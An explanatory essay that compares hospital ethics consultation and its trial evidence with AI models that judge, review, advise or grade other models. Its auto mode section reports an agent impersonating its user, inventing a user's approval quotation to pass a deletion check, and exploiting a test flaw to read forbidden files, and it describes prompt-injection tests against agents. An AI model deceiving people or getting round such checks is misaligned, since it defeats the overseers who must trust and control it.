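# What hospital ethics consultation teaches about AI systems that advise other AIs on values

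## What is clinical ethics consultation?

Clinical ethics consultation is a hospital service that helps patients, families and staff who face uncertainty or conflict about values in a patient's care. Typical questions are whether to stop a ventilator, who may speak for an unconscious patient, and whether doctors must give a treatment they think is useless. Such decisions are value-laden, meaning that they depend not only on medical facts but also on how people weigh a longer life against suffering, or a family's wishes against a doctor's judgment. Ethics consultants, who are often doctors, nurses, social workers or chaplains by profession, carry out the consultations. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), the main professional body for the field in the United States, uses the term "case consultation" only for help with a specific patient whose care is under way.

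Most American hospitals offer ethics consultation, but most of those seldom use it. Fox, Danis and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals*, studied 462 general hospitals from a random sample of 600. They estimated that 86 percent of US general hospitals have a consultation service and that these services together handle about 68,000 cases a year. The median service had handled three cases in the previous year, though the median was 32 in hospitals with 500 beds or more.

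AI developers now use some models to judge, correct or advise other models on value-laden decisions. This raises questions that hospitals have worked on for about fifty years: whether such advice does any good, who should give it, and how much weight it should carry.

### From committees that decided to committees that advise

Clinical ethics consultation descends from committees that made decisions themselves. Pope (2011), in *Legal Briefing*, traces ethics committees to three kinds of body in the 1960s: therapeutic abortion committees, dialysis selection committees and the early boards that reviewed research on human subjects.

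Before 1973, American states in theory let doctors perform an abortion if the pregnancy threatened the woman's life, and doctors had to judge what counted as a threat. By the middle of the century, many doctors worried that their hospitals were approving too many abortions, and hospitals set up committees to formalise the approvals. According to History News Network's *Texas Allows Abortion to Save a Woman's Life. Right?*, the doctors feared for their reputations and licences, although by the 1950s prosecutors had not charged any doctor over an abortion in a hospital. Some hospitals imposed quotas. The committees favoured the private, mainly white patients of the hospital's own physicians over poorer patients and patients of colour. By one estimate, the number of abortions hospitals approved fell from roughly 30,000 in the early 1940s to about 8,000 by the mid-1960s.

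The dialysis committee was formed because there were too few places for the patients who needed treatment. In Seattle, the physician Belding Scribner had developed a permanent shunt, a tube with a valve that let doctors connect a patient to an artificial kidney repeatedly. University of Washington Magazine's *A stroke of genius saved countless lives with dialysis* reports that the centre that opened there in 1962 could treat 12 patients, while 60 needed a place. A minister, a housewife, a lawyer, a banker, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon chose among them. Aulisio (2016) writes in *Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?* that they considered age, sex, marital status, net worth and "future potential". Critics called them the "God Committee" and accused them of grading people by social worth. But Scribner had recognised, as later committees took for granted, that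 medical criteria could exclude a few patients but could not settle who among the rest should get the machine.

The idea of doctors consulting a committee gained legal standing in 1976, when the New Jersey Supreme Court decided *In Re Quinlan*. Karen Quinlan, aged 21, had fallen unconscious after a drug overdose and remained in a vegetative state on a respirator. Her parents asked the hospital to remove it, but the doctors refused because they regarded removal as a form of killing. The court sided with the parents and set out a procedure for withdrawing the respirator. If the family and the responsible physicians agreed to withdraw it, the physicians had to consult the hospital's "Ethics Committee". If the committee agreed that Quinlan had no reasonable possibility of returning to a "cognitive, sapient state", the doctors could go ahead without anyone facing civil or criminal liability.

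The judges took the idea from an article by the physician Karen Teel. They liked it mainly because a committee spreads responsibility for a hard decision, as a court of several judges does. They also hoped a committee would screen out cases in which a relative or doctor had unworthy motives. Yet they asked the committee a medical question, about prognosis. Heitman (1995) points out in *Institutional Ethics Committees* that the judges also wrongly assumed such committees were common in hospitals. A presidential commission surveyed 602 hospitals in 1982 and found that only 3 percent had one.

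Hospital ethics committees then spread quickly, with much of the support coming from organisations that wanted to keep government out of treatment decisions. In 1982 a disabled newborn known as Baby Doe died in Indiana after the parents declined treatment, and the federal government responded with rules against withholding care from such infants. The American Academy of Pediatrics and the American Hospital Association backed local committees as an alternative to federal investigation. Aulisio puts the share of US hospitals with a committee at about 1 percent in the early 1980s, over 60 percent by the end of that decade and over 90 percent by the late 1990s. A 1983 survey that Heitman cites gives a higher early figure, 26 percent of the hospitals that answered, perhaps because hospitals with a committee were more likely to answer.

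This growth did not depend on evidence that committees worked. The presidential commission wanted more study of their outcomes before anyone recommended them. In 1990 Congress dropped a clause that would have required them, amid widespread concern that nobody knew how effective they were. But from 1992 the Joint Commission, the hospitals' private accrediting body, required a "mechanism" for considering ethical issues in patient care. Hospitals depend on its accreditation for payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Most met the requirement with an ethics committee.

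### Three forms and three tasks

A hospital can send one consultant, a small team or the whole committee. Hester and Schonfeld (2022) compare these options in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook for committee members. A single trained consultant can respond quickly and meet people wherever they are. A full committee brings many professions and outlooks to a case, which partly makes up for limited training in ethics, but it is slow to assemble and may overwhelm a family. A small team drawn from the committee is a compromise between the two, and it is the most common choice. Among hospitals with an active service, Fox and colleagues found that 65 percent generally use a small team, 19 percent an individual and 16 percent the full committee. Large hospitals rely more on individuals, who handle nearly half the cases in hospitals with 400 beds or more.

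Advising on cases is a committee's most visible task, but the committee also teaches staff about ethics and helps to write or review hospital policy, for instance on who may decide for a patient who cannot. A good policy can settle a recurring dispute in advance. *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals* (Danis, Fox and colleagues, 2021) used the same national survey to estimate that 97 percent of hospitals have some kind of ethics programme. In 77 percent, the programme is responsible for teaching all staff, and programmes review existing policies more often than they develop new ones.

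### A dispute over life support, step by step

*Clinical Ethics Consultation*, a 2016 issue of the AMA Journal of Ethics, includes a fictional case that shows how a consultation runs and how it can fail. Mrs. Ludford, 48, has spent five years in a persistent vegetative state after a riding accident and is now in intensive care with a suspected massive stroke. Her doctors and nurses agree that she should receive comfort care instead. Her husband and two adult children want everything done to keep her alive and threaten to sue if the hospital withholds treatment.

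Real cases look much the same. In HCPLive's *Clinical Ethics Consultation in Practice, With Aliza Narva, JD, MSN* (2026), the director of ethics at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania recalls a 65-year-old woman, also in a persistent vegetative state, who spent a year and a half in intensive care. Staff kept her on a breathing tube and, at times, dialysis. Her husband felt that a beating heart was all she would want.

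Doctors often call such treatment futile, which can mean either that it cannot have its physical effect or that it is unlikely to achieve what the patient or family hopes for. The first is a medical judgment. The Pennsylvania case was of the second kind, since the treatment kept the woman alive. Whether to prolong the life of someone who will never regain awareness is a question about goals, and this is the question ethics consultants are asked to help with.

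Mrs. Ludford's doctors are the requesters, the people who ask for the consultation. The consultant's first job is to find out what they are asking. Orr and Shelton (2009), whose paper *A Process and Format for Clinical Ethics Consultation* describes a procedure they developed over 20 years of bedside work, say this is often the hardest part. "Can you help us figure out what to do?" is not yet an ethics question. The bioethicists Hannah Lipman and Tia Powell, who comment on the Ludford case, warn that a requester may hope for an ally who will quickly endorse the team's plan, and that the consultant must correct this mistake at once. Orr and Shelton will not run a formal consultation until they have made sure that the attending physician, the doctor in charge, knows about the request.

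The consultant then reads the chart, which includes the admission history, recent progress notes, specialists' reports, social workers' notes and any advance directive, a document stating in advance what treatment a person would want. Next, the consultant talks with the nurse on duty, who knows what the machines are doing and how the patient has been over the past day or two, and with the physicians, who know the prognosis, though each may describe it differently. The patient's own family doctor may remember what she once said about her values, but Orr and Shelton note that hospital staff often forget to ask. The consultant also visits Mrs. Ludford, who cannot speak, and asks her relatives what kind of person she was.

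Not all services follow the whole procedure. In the survey by Fox and colleagues, one well-informed person at each hospital reported what its service did. According to these reports, 93 percent of services often or always examined the chart, and 91 percent often or always talked individually with clinical staff. Only 70 percent often or always talked individually with patients or relatives, and 63 percent often or always observed the patient.

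In the Ludford case, the conversations break down for another reason. The family learns that several of the hospital's physicians sit on the ethics committee and refuses to meet anyone connected with the committee.

If the family had agreed, the consultant would probably have called a meeting with the attending physician, a nurse, the relatives, and perhaps a social worker or chaplain. In these meetings she practices ethics facilitation, which means she helps the parties reach a decision they can justify but does not decide for them. The doctors may learn who the patient was, and the family may learn what each treatment can achieve and how it would burden the patient. They may still not agree. In the Pennsylvania case, Narva recalls "meetings and meetings and meetings" with the husband. Doctors had taken about 15 years to diagnose his wife's rare neurological disease, and Narva did not appreciate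 at the time how much this explained his refusal to let go.

For the analysis, Lipman and Powell list five questions that the Ludford case might raise. One is whether prolonging life is an appropriate goal, given her condition before the stroke. Another is when a team may decline to offer a treatment that the family demands. Much depends on the prognosis. If Mrs. Ludford is dying whatever anyone does, the dispute over intensive care no longer matters and the staff should turn to supporting her family. If she could return to her earlier state, the team needs to know what she would have considered a life worth living, but the people who can tell them have stopped talking.

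Lipman and Powell therefore recommend very little. They would coach the team on how to rebuild trust, for example by asking the family for stories about the patient, and how to say plainly what it does and does not know about her prognosis. They would not recommend for or against ending life support over the family's objection, since that would mean taking a side. The drawback is that treatment continues in the meantime, and some of the physicians in the case think the family is refusing to meet in order to force this.

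Finally the consultant writes a report for the patient's medical record, if possible on the day of the request. Orr and Shelton put the ethics question first, then a narrative of the case, an assessment, a discussion and the recommendations. The narrative has to include every fact used in the reasoning. According to Fox and colleagues, consultants enter about 81 percent of cases in the medical record, and 52 percent in detail.

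Whoever has authority over the decision may reject the advice. Under the ASBH draft standards, a patient who can decide for herself may refuse any treatment. If she cannot, a legally authorised surrogate, often a relative, generally decides for her. Neither may demand treatment that is not medically appropriate, so the Ludfords' wishes alone do not settle the case. If the parties cannot agree on who should decide, they can use the hospital's dispute procedure and, as a last resort, go to court.

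Doctors reject advice too. In another fictional case in the AMA Journal of Ethics, a senior oncologist refuses to appear before the ethics committee about a dying 17-year-old girl, and denies any duty to tell her parents what it recommends. David Seres, a physician commenting on the case, wants the committee to remain an adviser, but he would override the oncologist's refusal to tell the parents if it could harm the patient. Some laws give a committee the power to block a decision. Pope reports that under a 2011 amendment in Taiwan, a family's request to stop life support for a patient who can no longer decide needs the approval of an independent ethics committee.

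### Matching the hospital roles to AI

A similar division of roles fits an AI system in which one model advises another. The table matches the roles by inference from what each party does, and this matching does not appear in any of the works named above.

| In the hospital | In AI | Common role |
|---|---|---|
| Requester, such as the doctor in charge | Acting model, which gives the answer or takes the action | Seeks guidance and may be free to reject it |
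| Ethics consultant | Adviser model | Gives guidance on a value-laden decision |
| Hospital | Developer | Provides the adviser and sets the rules for its use |
| Patient | Affected person: the user or a third party | Bears the consequences |

The comparison between hospital ethics consultation and AI advisers is imperfect because a model can be copied and rerun. A developer can put one case to an adviser model a thousand times, change a single word and ask again, or use two copies of the same model as adviser and advised. Hospital staff can't rerun a consultation. Once the Ludfords had lost trust in the ethics consultant, nobody could start the conversation afresh.

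The comparison between a hospital and an AI developer is also loose. A hospital employs both its doctors and its ethics consultants, but they acquired their training, professional duties and convictions elsewhere. An AI developer may build both the adviser model and the acting model, and can then pass the same mistake about values to both.

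## How do AI models review or advise other models on values?

When AI developers use one model to check another's values, the checking model is usually a reviewer. It scores, approves or blocks the acting model's output, and the acting model is not free to reject the verdict. Adviser models, which offer guidance that the acting model may reject, exist mostly as prototypes and proposals. Depending on when it acts, a checking model can shape the acting model's habits during training, stop a single step before it happens, or grade a conversation after it ends.

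### Judging answers during training

Chat models learn much of their conduct from comparisons. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A separate program, the preference model, learns to predict their picks and can then score new answers. Training makes the chat model more likely to give answers that score well.

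Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, kept this method in *Constitutional AI* (2022) but had a model make the comparisons about harm. For judging harm, people supplied only a short list of written principles, which the researchers called a constitution, and a few worked examples.

The method begins with a model correcting its own answers. In one example, the researchers asked a model trained only to be helpful how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and it recommended an app. They then told it to identify ways its answer was harmful, unethical or illegal, and it wrote that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. When they told it to rewrite the answer, it advised against hacking. The researchers had a model go through this cycle four times for each of about 183,000 requests meant to provoke harmful answers, each time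 with a principle picked at random from a list of 16. They then trained a model on the rewritten answers, along with helpful answers to ordinary requests.

Next, the retrained model wrote two answers to each provocative request. Another model, the feedback model, received the conversation, both answers and one principle, which it used to compare the answers. One of the principles asks which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The feedback model gave each answer a probability, such as 70 percent for A and 30 percent for B. The preference model learned from these probabilities, so a close call counted for less than a clear one. The researchers mixed these comparisons with about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness to train the preference model, then used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

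The researchers also tried having the feedback model reason in writing before it chose. It then gave probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent for nearly every choice, and the models trained on those choices gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent worked better.

Crowdworkers judged the finished models trained on AI feedback significantly less harmful than those trained on human feedback. But the written critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models improved their answers about as much when they skipped the critique. So a better answer did not show that the model had correctly identified what was wrong with the first one. With too much training, models also became preachy or told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" regardless of what they had asked.

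Bai and colleagues chose the principles themselves, in what they call a fairly ad hoc way, and thought a larger group of stakeholders should redo the work. The feedback model's verdict is binding in that it changes the acting model. No person labelled the comparisons about harm, so people could notice any difference between the feedback model's judgment and a human's only later, when they tested the trained model.

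Constitutional AI trains a model on answers and scores, not on the text of the principles behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that also teaches the model the text. It starts with a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, that has had no safety training. The researchers give the model a request and the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy, and the model reasons from the policy to an answer. The request, reasoning and answer together form a training example. A judge model that can also read the policy filters these examples. The researchers then train the model on the remaining examples with the policy text removed, so that it learns to recall the policy without seeing it. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the judge model supplies the reward, again using the policy.

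OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks, in a simple letter-substitution code, how to take payments for a pornographic website without the police tracing them. The model decodes the message, checks it against the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. People write the policy, but nobody has to write or label the answers. OpenAI counts this as an advantage because the method can scale up without human-labelled data. But without human labels, if the judge model misreads the policy, the mistake can pass straight into training.

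### What developers train towards in 2026

Neither company publishes its full training method, but both publish the standard they train towards. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that also explains the reasons for the principles. Its list of authors includes "several Claude models". Anthropic's announcement says that its current practice grew out of constitutional AI, and that Claude now produces training material from the document by writing conversations in which the constitution might matter, writing answers that fit it, and ranking possible answers. Anthropic also asked outside experts and earlier Claude models to comment on the text. A Claude model may thus help to write the standard, invent the cases and rank the answers, so the judge and the model in training are more likely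 to share the same mistakes.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company may propose changes and that staff from many departments approve the final text. The company still lists deliberative alignment among its techniques but calls them "not a complete solution", because a model can behave well in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in new situations. OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people to read and debate, whereas Anthropic writes its constitution mainly for Claude.

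Such standards settle questions on which thoughtful people differ. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The correct response is to supply the plan, and an answer that stresses the need to justify such a company ethically counts as a violation. OpenAI wants its models to respect users' freedom and does not want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". An ethics consultant might well think the question of justification was worth raising, but a judge model that applies the Model Spec has to mark down an answer that stresses it.

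The companies' latest reports add little about how the training works. Developers publish a system card, a report on a model's tests, when they release the model. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes training aimed at the values in the constitution but does not give the steps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November system card, found no meaningful change in how it describes training.

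### Blocking an action before it happens

Some models act as agents: they run commands, change files or send messages as well as answer questions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user by default to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people who repeatedly have to click "approve" stop paying close attention. In March 2026 Anthropic therefore introduced auto mode, in which a reviewer model handles most of these approvals. Mykola Kondratiuk, a director at Playtika, observed in InfoQ (2026) that AI now approves actions as well as taking them.

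The review has two stages. A fast filter lets most steps through, and uncertain ones get a closer look. The reviewer sees what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do, but not the agent's reasoning. Backslash Security explains that an agent could otherwise persuade the reviewer to approve something dangerous. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*, the reviewer also does not see the results of the agent's earlier steps, such as the contents of web pages, because an attacker could plant text there to manipulate the reviewer. Ethics consultants, by contrast, begin by finding out what the requester thinks and why.

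Anthropic writes the default rules, which block actions such as mass deletions in cloud storage and sending sensitive data to outsiders. Customers can add to these rules. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a customer's own prohibitions apply before the reviewer considers a step, and the customer can list the websites and storage it trusts.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent must comply. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that Claude then usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After repeated blocks, the system goes back to asking the user for approval, according to The Decoder. People therefore see some of the disagreements between agent and reviewer, but they get no alert when the reviewer approves an action by mistake.

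This design is widely used. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* includes the case of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company that gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees.

Anthropic's September system card reports a test of auto mode on 110 simulated browsing tasks containing malicious instructions meant to hijack the agent. Without safeguards, at least one attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 10 of the tasks, while no attacks succeeded with auto mode on. Auto mode includes both the reviewer and a separate detector for such instructions, so the test does not show how much the reviewer contributed.

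Cases from Anthropic's internal use come closer to questions of conduct. In one, a user told Fable 5.1 to "post" a code review, and a helper agent refused because the order had not come directly from the user. Fable 5.1 started a new helper and, writing as the user, falsely claimed to have written the review personally. Auto mode blocked the command. In another case, a safety check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 satisfied it with a quotation the user never wrote. Anthropic found such evasions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored.

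Auto mode mostly checks for damage and missing permission. Both matter ethically, but a reviewer can often judge them by comparing the user's instructions with the proposed step. That comparison helps much less when the user has clearly asked for something and the question is whether anyone should do it.

### Offering advice that does not bind

*Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI based Systems* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) presents MALEA, a prototype that helps people plan software but does not advise an agent that is about to act. Given a description of a program, one agent drafts ethical requirements for it, such as how it should protect users' data. A second agent checks the wording, a third, the ethics advocate, criticises the substance, and a fourth writes up the result.

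The researchers told the advocate to consider transparency, fairness and data, three themes from an existing set of cards for discussing AI ethics. The advocate either asks for changes or declares the requirements "approved from an ethics point of view". After two rounds of criticism, the program ends the discussion and keeps the current draft, whether or not the advocate is satisfied.

To test MALEA, the researchers interviewed two developers, one of an app that detects fake reviews and one of an app that translates Saudi Sign Language. The interviews produced 21 ethical requirements. MALEA and a single prompt to the same underlying model each covered 14 of them. The paper reports recall (the share of requirements found) of 81 percent for MALEA and 75 percent for the single prompt, but those figures count a requirement from the interviews more than once if several generated ones match it.

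MALEA produced 16 relevant requirements that were missing from both the developers' lists and the single prompt's output, while the single prompt produced five of its own. Neither MALEA nor the single prompt included the rule that people who provide data for the sign-language app must sign a consent form. Yamani and colleagues ran each case only once and conclude that people must review the drafts. MALEA leaves some blanks for reviewers to fill in, such as where it lacks a figure for how much unfairness is acceptable.

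A proposal from medicine comes closer to a hospital consultation. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent in charge of a 67-year-old patient with advanced pancreatic cancer. Two lines of treatment have failed, and the patient wants to continue aggressive treatment whatever the prognosis. Recommending palliative care would override the patient's wishes, but the side effects of further treatment may hasten the patient's death.

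Bisson and colleagues want every such agent to consult an "Ethical Reasoning Module", which would review its decision and discuss it with the agent. The module could be part of the agent, a separate program or a service from another company, and regulators would have to approve it. It would record the discussion, including the trade-offs considered. Doctors, patients or their representatives could reject the agent's decision, and a person would have to step in when the stakes passed a set threshold, for instance when the outcome was irreversible. Hospital ethics committees would get tools and training to review the agents' decisions. Bisson and colleagues do not settle who prevails if the agent and the module still disagree in a case below the threshold, and they do not test a working module in the paper.

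Anthropic has used a model as a free adviser in practice, though to people rather than to another model. Before publishing the September system card, staff gave Claude Mythos 5 access to many of the company's internal discussions and asked whether the draft chapter on the new model's alignment was misleading or left out important concerns. It judged the chapter accurate but objected to some omissions, including two incidents that outside partners had observed. Anthropic did not follow all of the advice, but it printed the opinion with a reply explaining that it needed the partners' permission to describe those incidents.

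### Grading conduct afterwards

Developers also have models grade finished conversations. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI measures whether its models follow the Model Spec. OpenAI gives each model 596 short test conversations. GPT-5 Thinking then reads the Model Spec, the conversation with the model's answer, and a note on what compliance means in that case. It scores the answer from 1 to 7 five times, giving a reason each time. The answer counts as compliant if the median score is 6 or 7.

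By this measure, GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of cases and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. The highest score, 89 percent, went to GPT-5 Thinking, which also did the grading, so self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output, may have raised its score. People checked the method beforehand by labelling sample answers as compliant or not. Where the grader's result differed from a human label, they worked out whether the grader, the note or the label was wrong.

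In Anthropic's audit, an investigator model puts the model under test in simulated situations, and a judge model scores its behaviour on several dozen dimensions. The September system card reports about 4,100 sessions per model, based on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, the audit also tested adherence to the constitution. According to an online summary, *Constitutional Adherence*, the investigator set up situations in which the constitution calls for something different from what a generally well-behaved model would do. The judge scored each transcript from -3 for a clear violation to +3 for complete alignment.

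These grades come too late to change the conversation, but developers can use them to see where a model departs from the standard. People read only some of the cases. In the September assessment, Anthropic's experts read hundreds of the tens of thousands of transcripts that the tests generated. The tests also miss some problems. For example, an outside partner discovered that Fable 5.1 had used a flaw in a test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach.

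### Following one request

| Second model | Who writes the standard | What it sees | Does its output bind? | Do people see disagreements? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge | Developer | Request, answers, and a principle or policy | Yes, by changing the acting model | Rarely case by case | In use |
| Pre-action reviewer | Developer, with customers' additions | User's request and proposed step | Yes | Sometimes, after a block | In use |
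| Free adviser to a model | Researchers | Draft or planned decision | No | Depends on the record kept | Prototypes and proposals |
| Transcript grader | Developer | Finished conversation | No, but it can prompt later changes | In checks and samples | In use |

Suppose a man with dementia keeps asking for his wife, who died last year. His daughter asks an AI agent to send him a message every evening in his wife's name. The messages might comfort him, but they would also deceive him.

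A training judge would have dealt with the question months earlier and in general form, with no information about this father and no way to get any. It might have compared two answers to a similar request, one that set up the messages and one that declined and suggested other ways to offer comfort. Its choice, along with many thousands of others, would make the agent more or less likely to agree when the daughter writes.

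A pre-action reviewer like the one in Claude Code would check the first message against the daughter's instructions just before the agent sent it. She asked for exactly this, and the message destroys nothing, so the reviewer might well allow it. If the reviewer blocked the message, the agent could not send it, however good the agent's reasons.

The agent could consult a free adviser before deciding. The adviser might suggest asking the daughter whether her father ever said how he would want his family to handle this, and whether a recording of his wife's real voice might comfort him without the pretence. The agent could ask her, or ignore the advice and send the message. Unless the developer kept a record like the one Bisson and colleagues propose, the daughter might never learn that the adviser had raised a doubt.

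## Does ethics consultation improve patients' care?

Researchers have not shown that ethics consultation leads to better decisions about patients, because none of the trials measured whether the decisions were good, which is harder than counting outcomes such as days in intensive care. In some hospitals, patients who died had spent fewer days in intensive care if the researchers had offered a consultation. One small trial suggests that consultation helps staff and families agree. Most people who take part in consultations say they were helpful.

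The most trustworthy evidence comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides who is offered a consultation. Simpler comparisons can mislead because staff tend to call ethics consultants to the hardest cases, and those patients may do worse either way. *Ethical case interventions for adult patients* (Schildmann, Nadolny and colleagues, 2019), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, screened about 9,000 records for controlled studies and found only four that qualified, all randomised trials in intensive care. Each compared consultation with usual care, which could still include family meetings or a social worker.

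### Four trials in intensive care

Lawrence Schneiderman, a physician at the University of California, San Diego, led the first trial, published in 2000. Nurses in the adult and children's intensive care units of a university hospital picked out patients whose treatment had led to a conflict over values. The researchers compared 35 patients in the consultation group with 35 who received usual care, and 21 died in each group. Among those who died, patients in the consultation group had spent on average 9 fewer days in intensive care and 7.7 fewer on a ventilator. With so few deaths, a handful of very long stays could account for much of the difference.

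Schneiderman's second trial, published in 2003, covered 551 patients in seven hospitals. According to Relias Media's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*, nurses again looked for conflicts, such as disputes between family and staff over whether to continue aggressive treatment, or within the family over who should decide. According to the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which funded the trial, the consultants put the issues in plain ethical terms and covered the medical facts, the patient's known or likely wishes and the patient's quality of life. They then helped carry out what the parties agreed or looked for ways to resolve the disagreement.

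Many patients did not get the care they were randomly assigned. In the consultation group, 211 of 278 patients had a consultation, but so did 77 of 273 in the usual-care group, because staff could still request one for them. The researchers compared the groups as assigned (intention-to-treat analysis). This keeps the comparison fair, since patients who switch may differ from the rest, but it also tends to make any real effect look smaller.

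Among the patients who died, those in the consultation group spent an average of 8.7 days in hospital, against 11.6 in the usual-care group. They averaged 6.4 days in intensive care against 7.9, and 6.5 days on a ventilator against 8.2. The researchers reported all three differences as statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce gaps that large. The intensive care result is less certain than it looks. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of three days, twice what they found. When Schildmann and colleagues recalculated the margin of error, it ran from 3.4 fewer days to half a day more. A few very long stays can strongly affect such averages, so different statistical methods can give different answers.

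*Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU*, a trial by Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues (2013), tested whether stepping in earlier helps. The consultation was fully proactive, meaning the ethicist did not wait for a request or a conflict. At a San Francisco hospital, an ethicist visited every patient in the consultation group who had been in intensive care for five days, along with the patient's family. The ethicist asked about their values, looked for open or hidden conflicts and followed the patient until discharge.

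The trial included 384 patients, and consultation made no measurable difference. Patients who died had spent 11 days in intensive care in both groups. With consultation, they had spent 23 days in hospital and their treatment had cost about $167,000, compared with 21 days and about $165,000 without it. Schneiderman helped run the trial, so it would be hard to attribute the disappointing result to researchers who doubted the method.

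Chen, Chu and colleagues (2014) studied request-based consultation in *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*. Doctors and nurses in three surgical intensive care units at National Taiwan University Hospital made 62 requests. The researchers then randomly assigned 33 of the patients to consultation and 29 to usual care, although doctors overruled the assignment in a few cases. In 37 of the 62 cases, staff disagreed with the family. Staff and families reached agreement on the goal of care in 28 of the 33 consultation cases, but in only 7 of the 29 usual-care cases.

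Patients in Chen's consultation group also went home or died much sooner, after a median hospital stay of 25 days, compared with 70 in the other group. But the consultants can't have caused all of this 45-day difference. Counted from the start of the conflict, the median stay was 7 days with consultation and 21 without, a difference of 14 days. Medians do not subtract exactly, but much of the larger difference seems to have arisen before the conflict began, and so before a consultant could have affected it.

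| Trial | Patients | When the consultant came | Deaths: consultation v usual care | Days in intensive care with consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneiderman, 2000 | 70, one US hospital | After nurses noticed a conflict | 60% v 60% | 9 fewer (average, patients who died) |
| Schneiderman, 2003 | 551, seven US hospitals | After nurses noticed a conflict | 63% v 58% | 1.4 fewer (average, patients who died) |
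| Andereck and colleagues | 384, one US hospital | After five days in intensive care | 32% v 25% | No difference (median, patients who died) |
| Chen and colleagues | 62, one Taiwanese hospital | After a doctor or nurse asked | 79% v 72% | 13 fewer (median, all patients) |

Schildmann and colleagues suggest one reason Andereck's result differs from Schneiderman's. Schneiderman's consultants came when a conflict was visible or imminent, while Andereck's ethicist came because five days had passed. Many of those patients may have had no dispute to settle. This explanation is plausible, but no trial has compared the two approaches directly, and the hospitals also differed in other ways.

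### The trouble with counting only patients who died

Three of the four trials counted days of treatment only among patients who died in hospital. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but a consultation about whether to continue life support can affect who dies. The patients who died in one group may therefore differ from those who died in the other, which weakens the main advantage of a randomised trial.

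Suppose a trial puts 100 patients in each group. Because of consultation, ten patients who would have left hospital alive instead have their life support withdrawn and die on the day they would have left. Consultation changes nothing else, including how long anyone stays in intensive care.

| | Usual care | Consultation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 patients | Die after 10 days | Die after 10 days |
| 10 patients | Leave alive after 4 days | Die after 4 days |
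| 40 patients | Leave alive after 6 days | Leave alive after 6 days |
| Average stay of patients who died | 10 days | 9 days |
| Average stay of all patients | 7.8 days | 7.8 days |

Consultation saved no time in intensive care, and ten more people died, but researchers who looked only at the patients who died would conclude that it had saved a day. A benefit to patients can also lower the average. If consultants help some long-stay patients go home to die, those long stays drop out of the count.

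In Schneiderman's larger trial, 173 patients died in the consultation group and 156 in the usual-care group. Adjusted for the slightly different group sizes, that is 13 or 14 more deaths than expected at the usual-care rate. If consultation had done nothing except add those deaths, and the extra patients had all died almost at once, the average hospital stay of patients who died would have been about 0.9 days shorter. It was almost 3 days shorter, so extra deaths alone cannot explain the result. But consultation might have changed which patients died without changing the total much, and the published averages cannot rule that out.

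Chance could easily have produced the difference in deaths, but the physician Uday Nanavaty, commenting for Relias Media, pointed out that a gap of five percentage points might be significant in a larger trial. That result would support the fear that consultation is a polite way of ending life support. When Schildmann and colleagues pooled all four trials, the risk of death was 10 percent higher with consultation. The margin of error ran from 1 percent lower to 23 percent higher, so the trials don't show whether consultation affects the risk of death.

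A higher death rate would not by itself show that consultation had harmed anyone. Some patients do not want to be kept alive by machines, and for them an earlier death may be the right outcome. To tell these cases from harmful ones, researchers would need to know what each patient wanted.

### Is a shorter stay an ethical success?

Schneiderman and Andereck called the days they counted "nonbeneficial treatment", which Andereck and colleagues define as life-sustaining treatment for patients who had been in intensive care for five days and died in hospital. On this view, the treatment failed to save these patients, so giving less of it reduced their suffering without changing the outcome.

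Schneiderman also responded to the suspicion that the real aim of consultation was to save money or hasten death. He argued that consultation can turn attention from futile efforts to prolong life towards a comfortable and dignified death. Because the death rates in his trial did not differ significantly, he thought the trial should allay fears that consultation was a pretext for "pulling the plug".

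The weakness of this answer is that doctors can identify nonbeneficial treatment, defined this way, only after the patient has died. A patient who knows on the fifth day that she has a one-in-three chance of survival might reasonably want to continue treatment. If she dies a week later, that week's treatment counts as nonbeneficial under this definition. Schildmann and colleagues add that some treatment before death probably did benefit patients, in the sense that it matched their wishes and values. The husband in the Pennsylvania case thought a beating heart was all his wife would want. If he was right, the ventilator was giving her something she valued.

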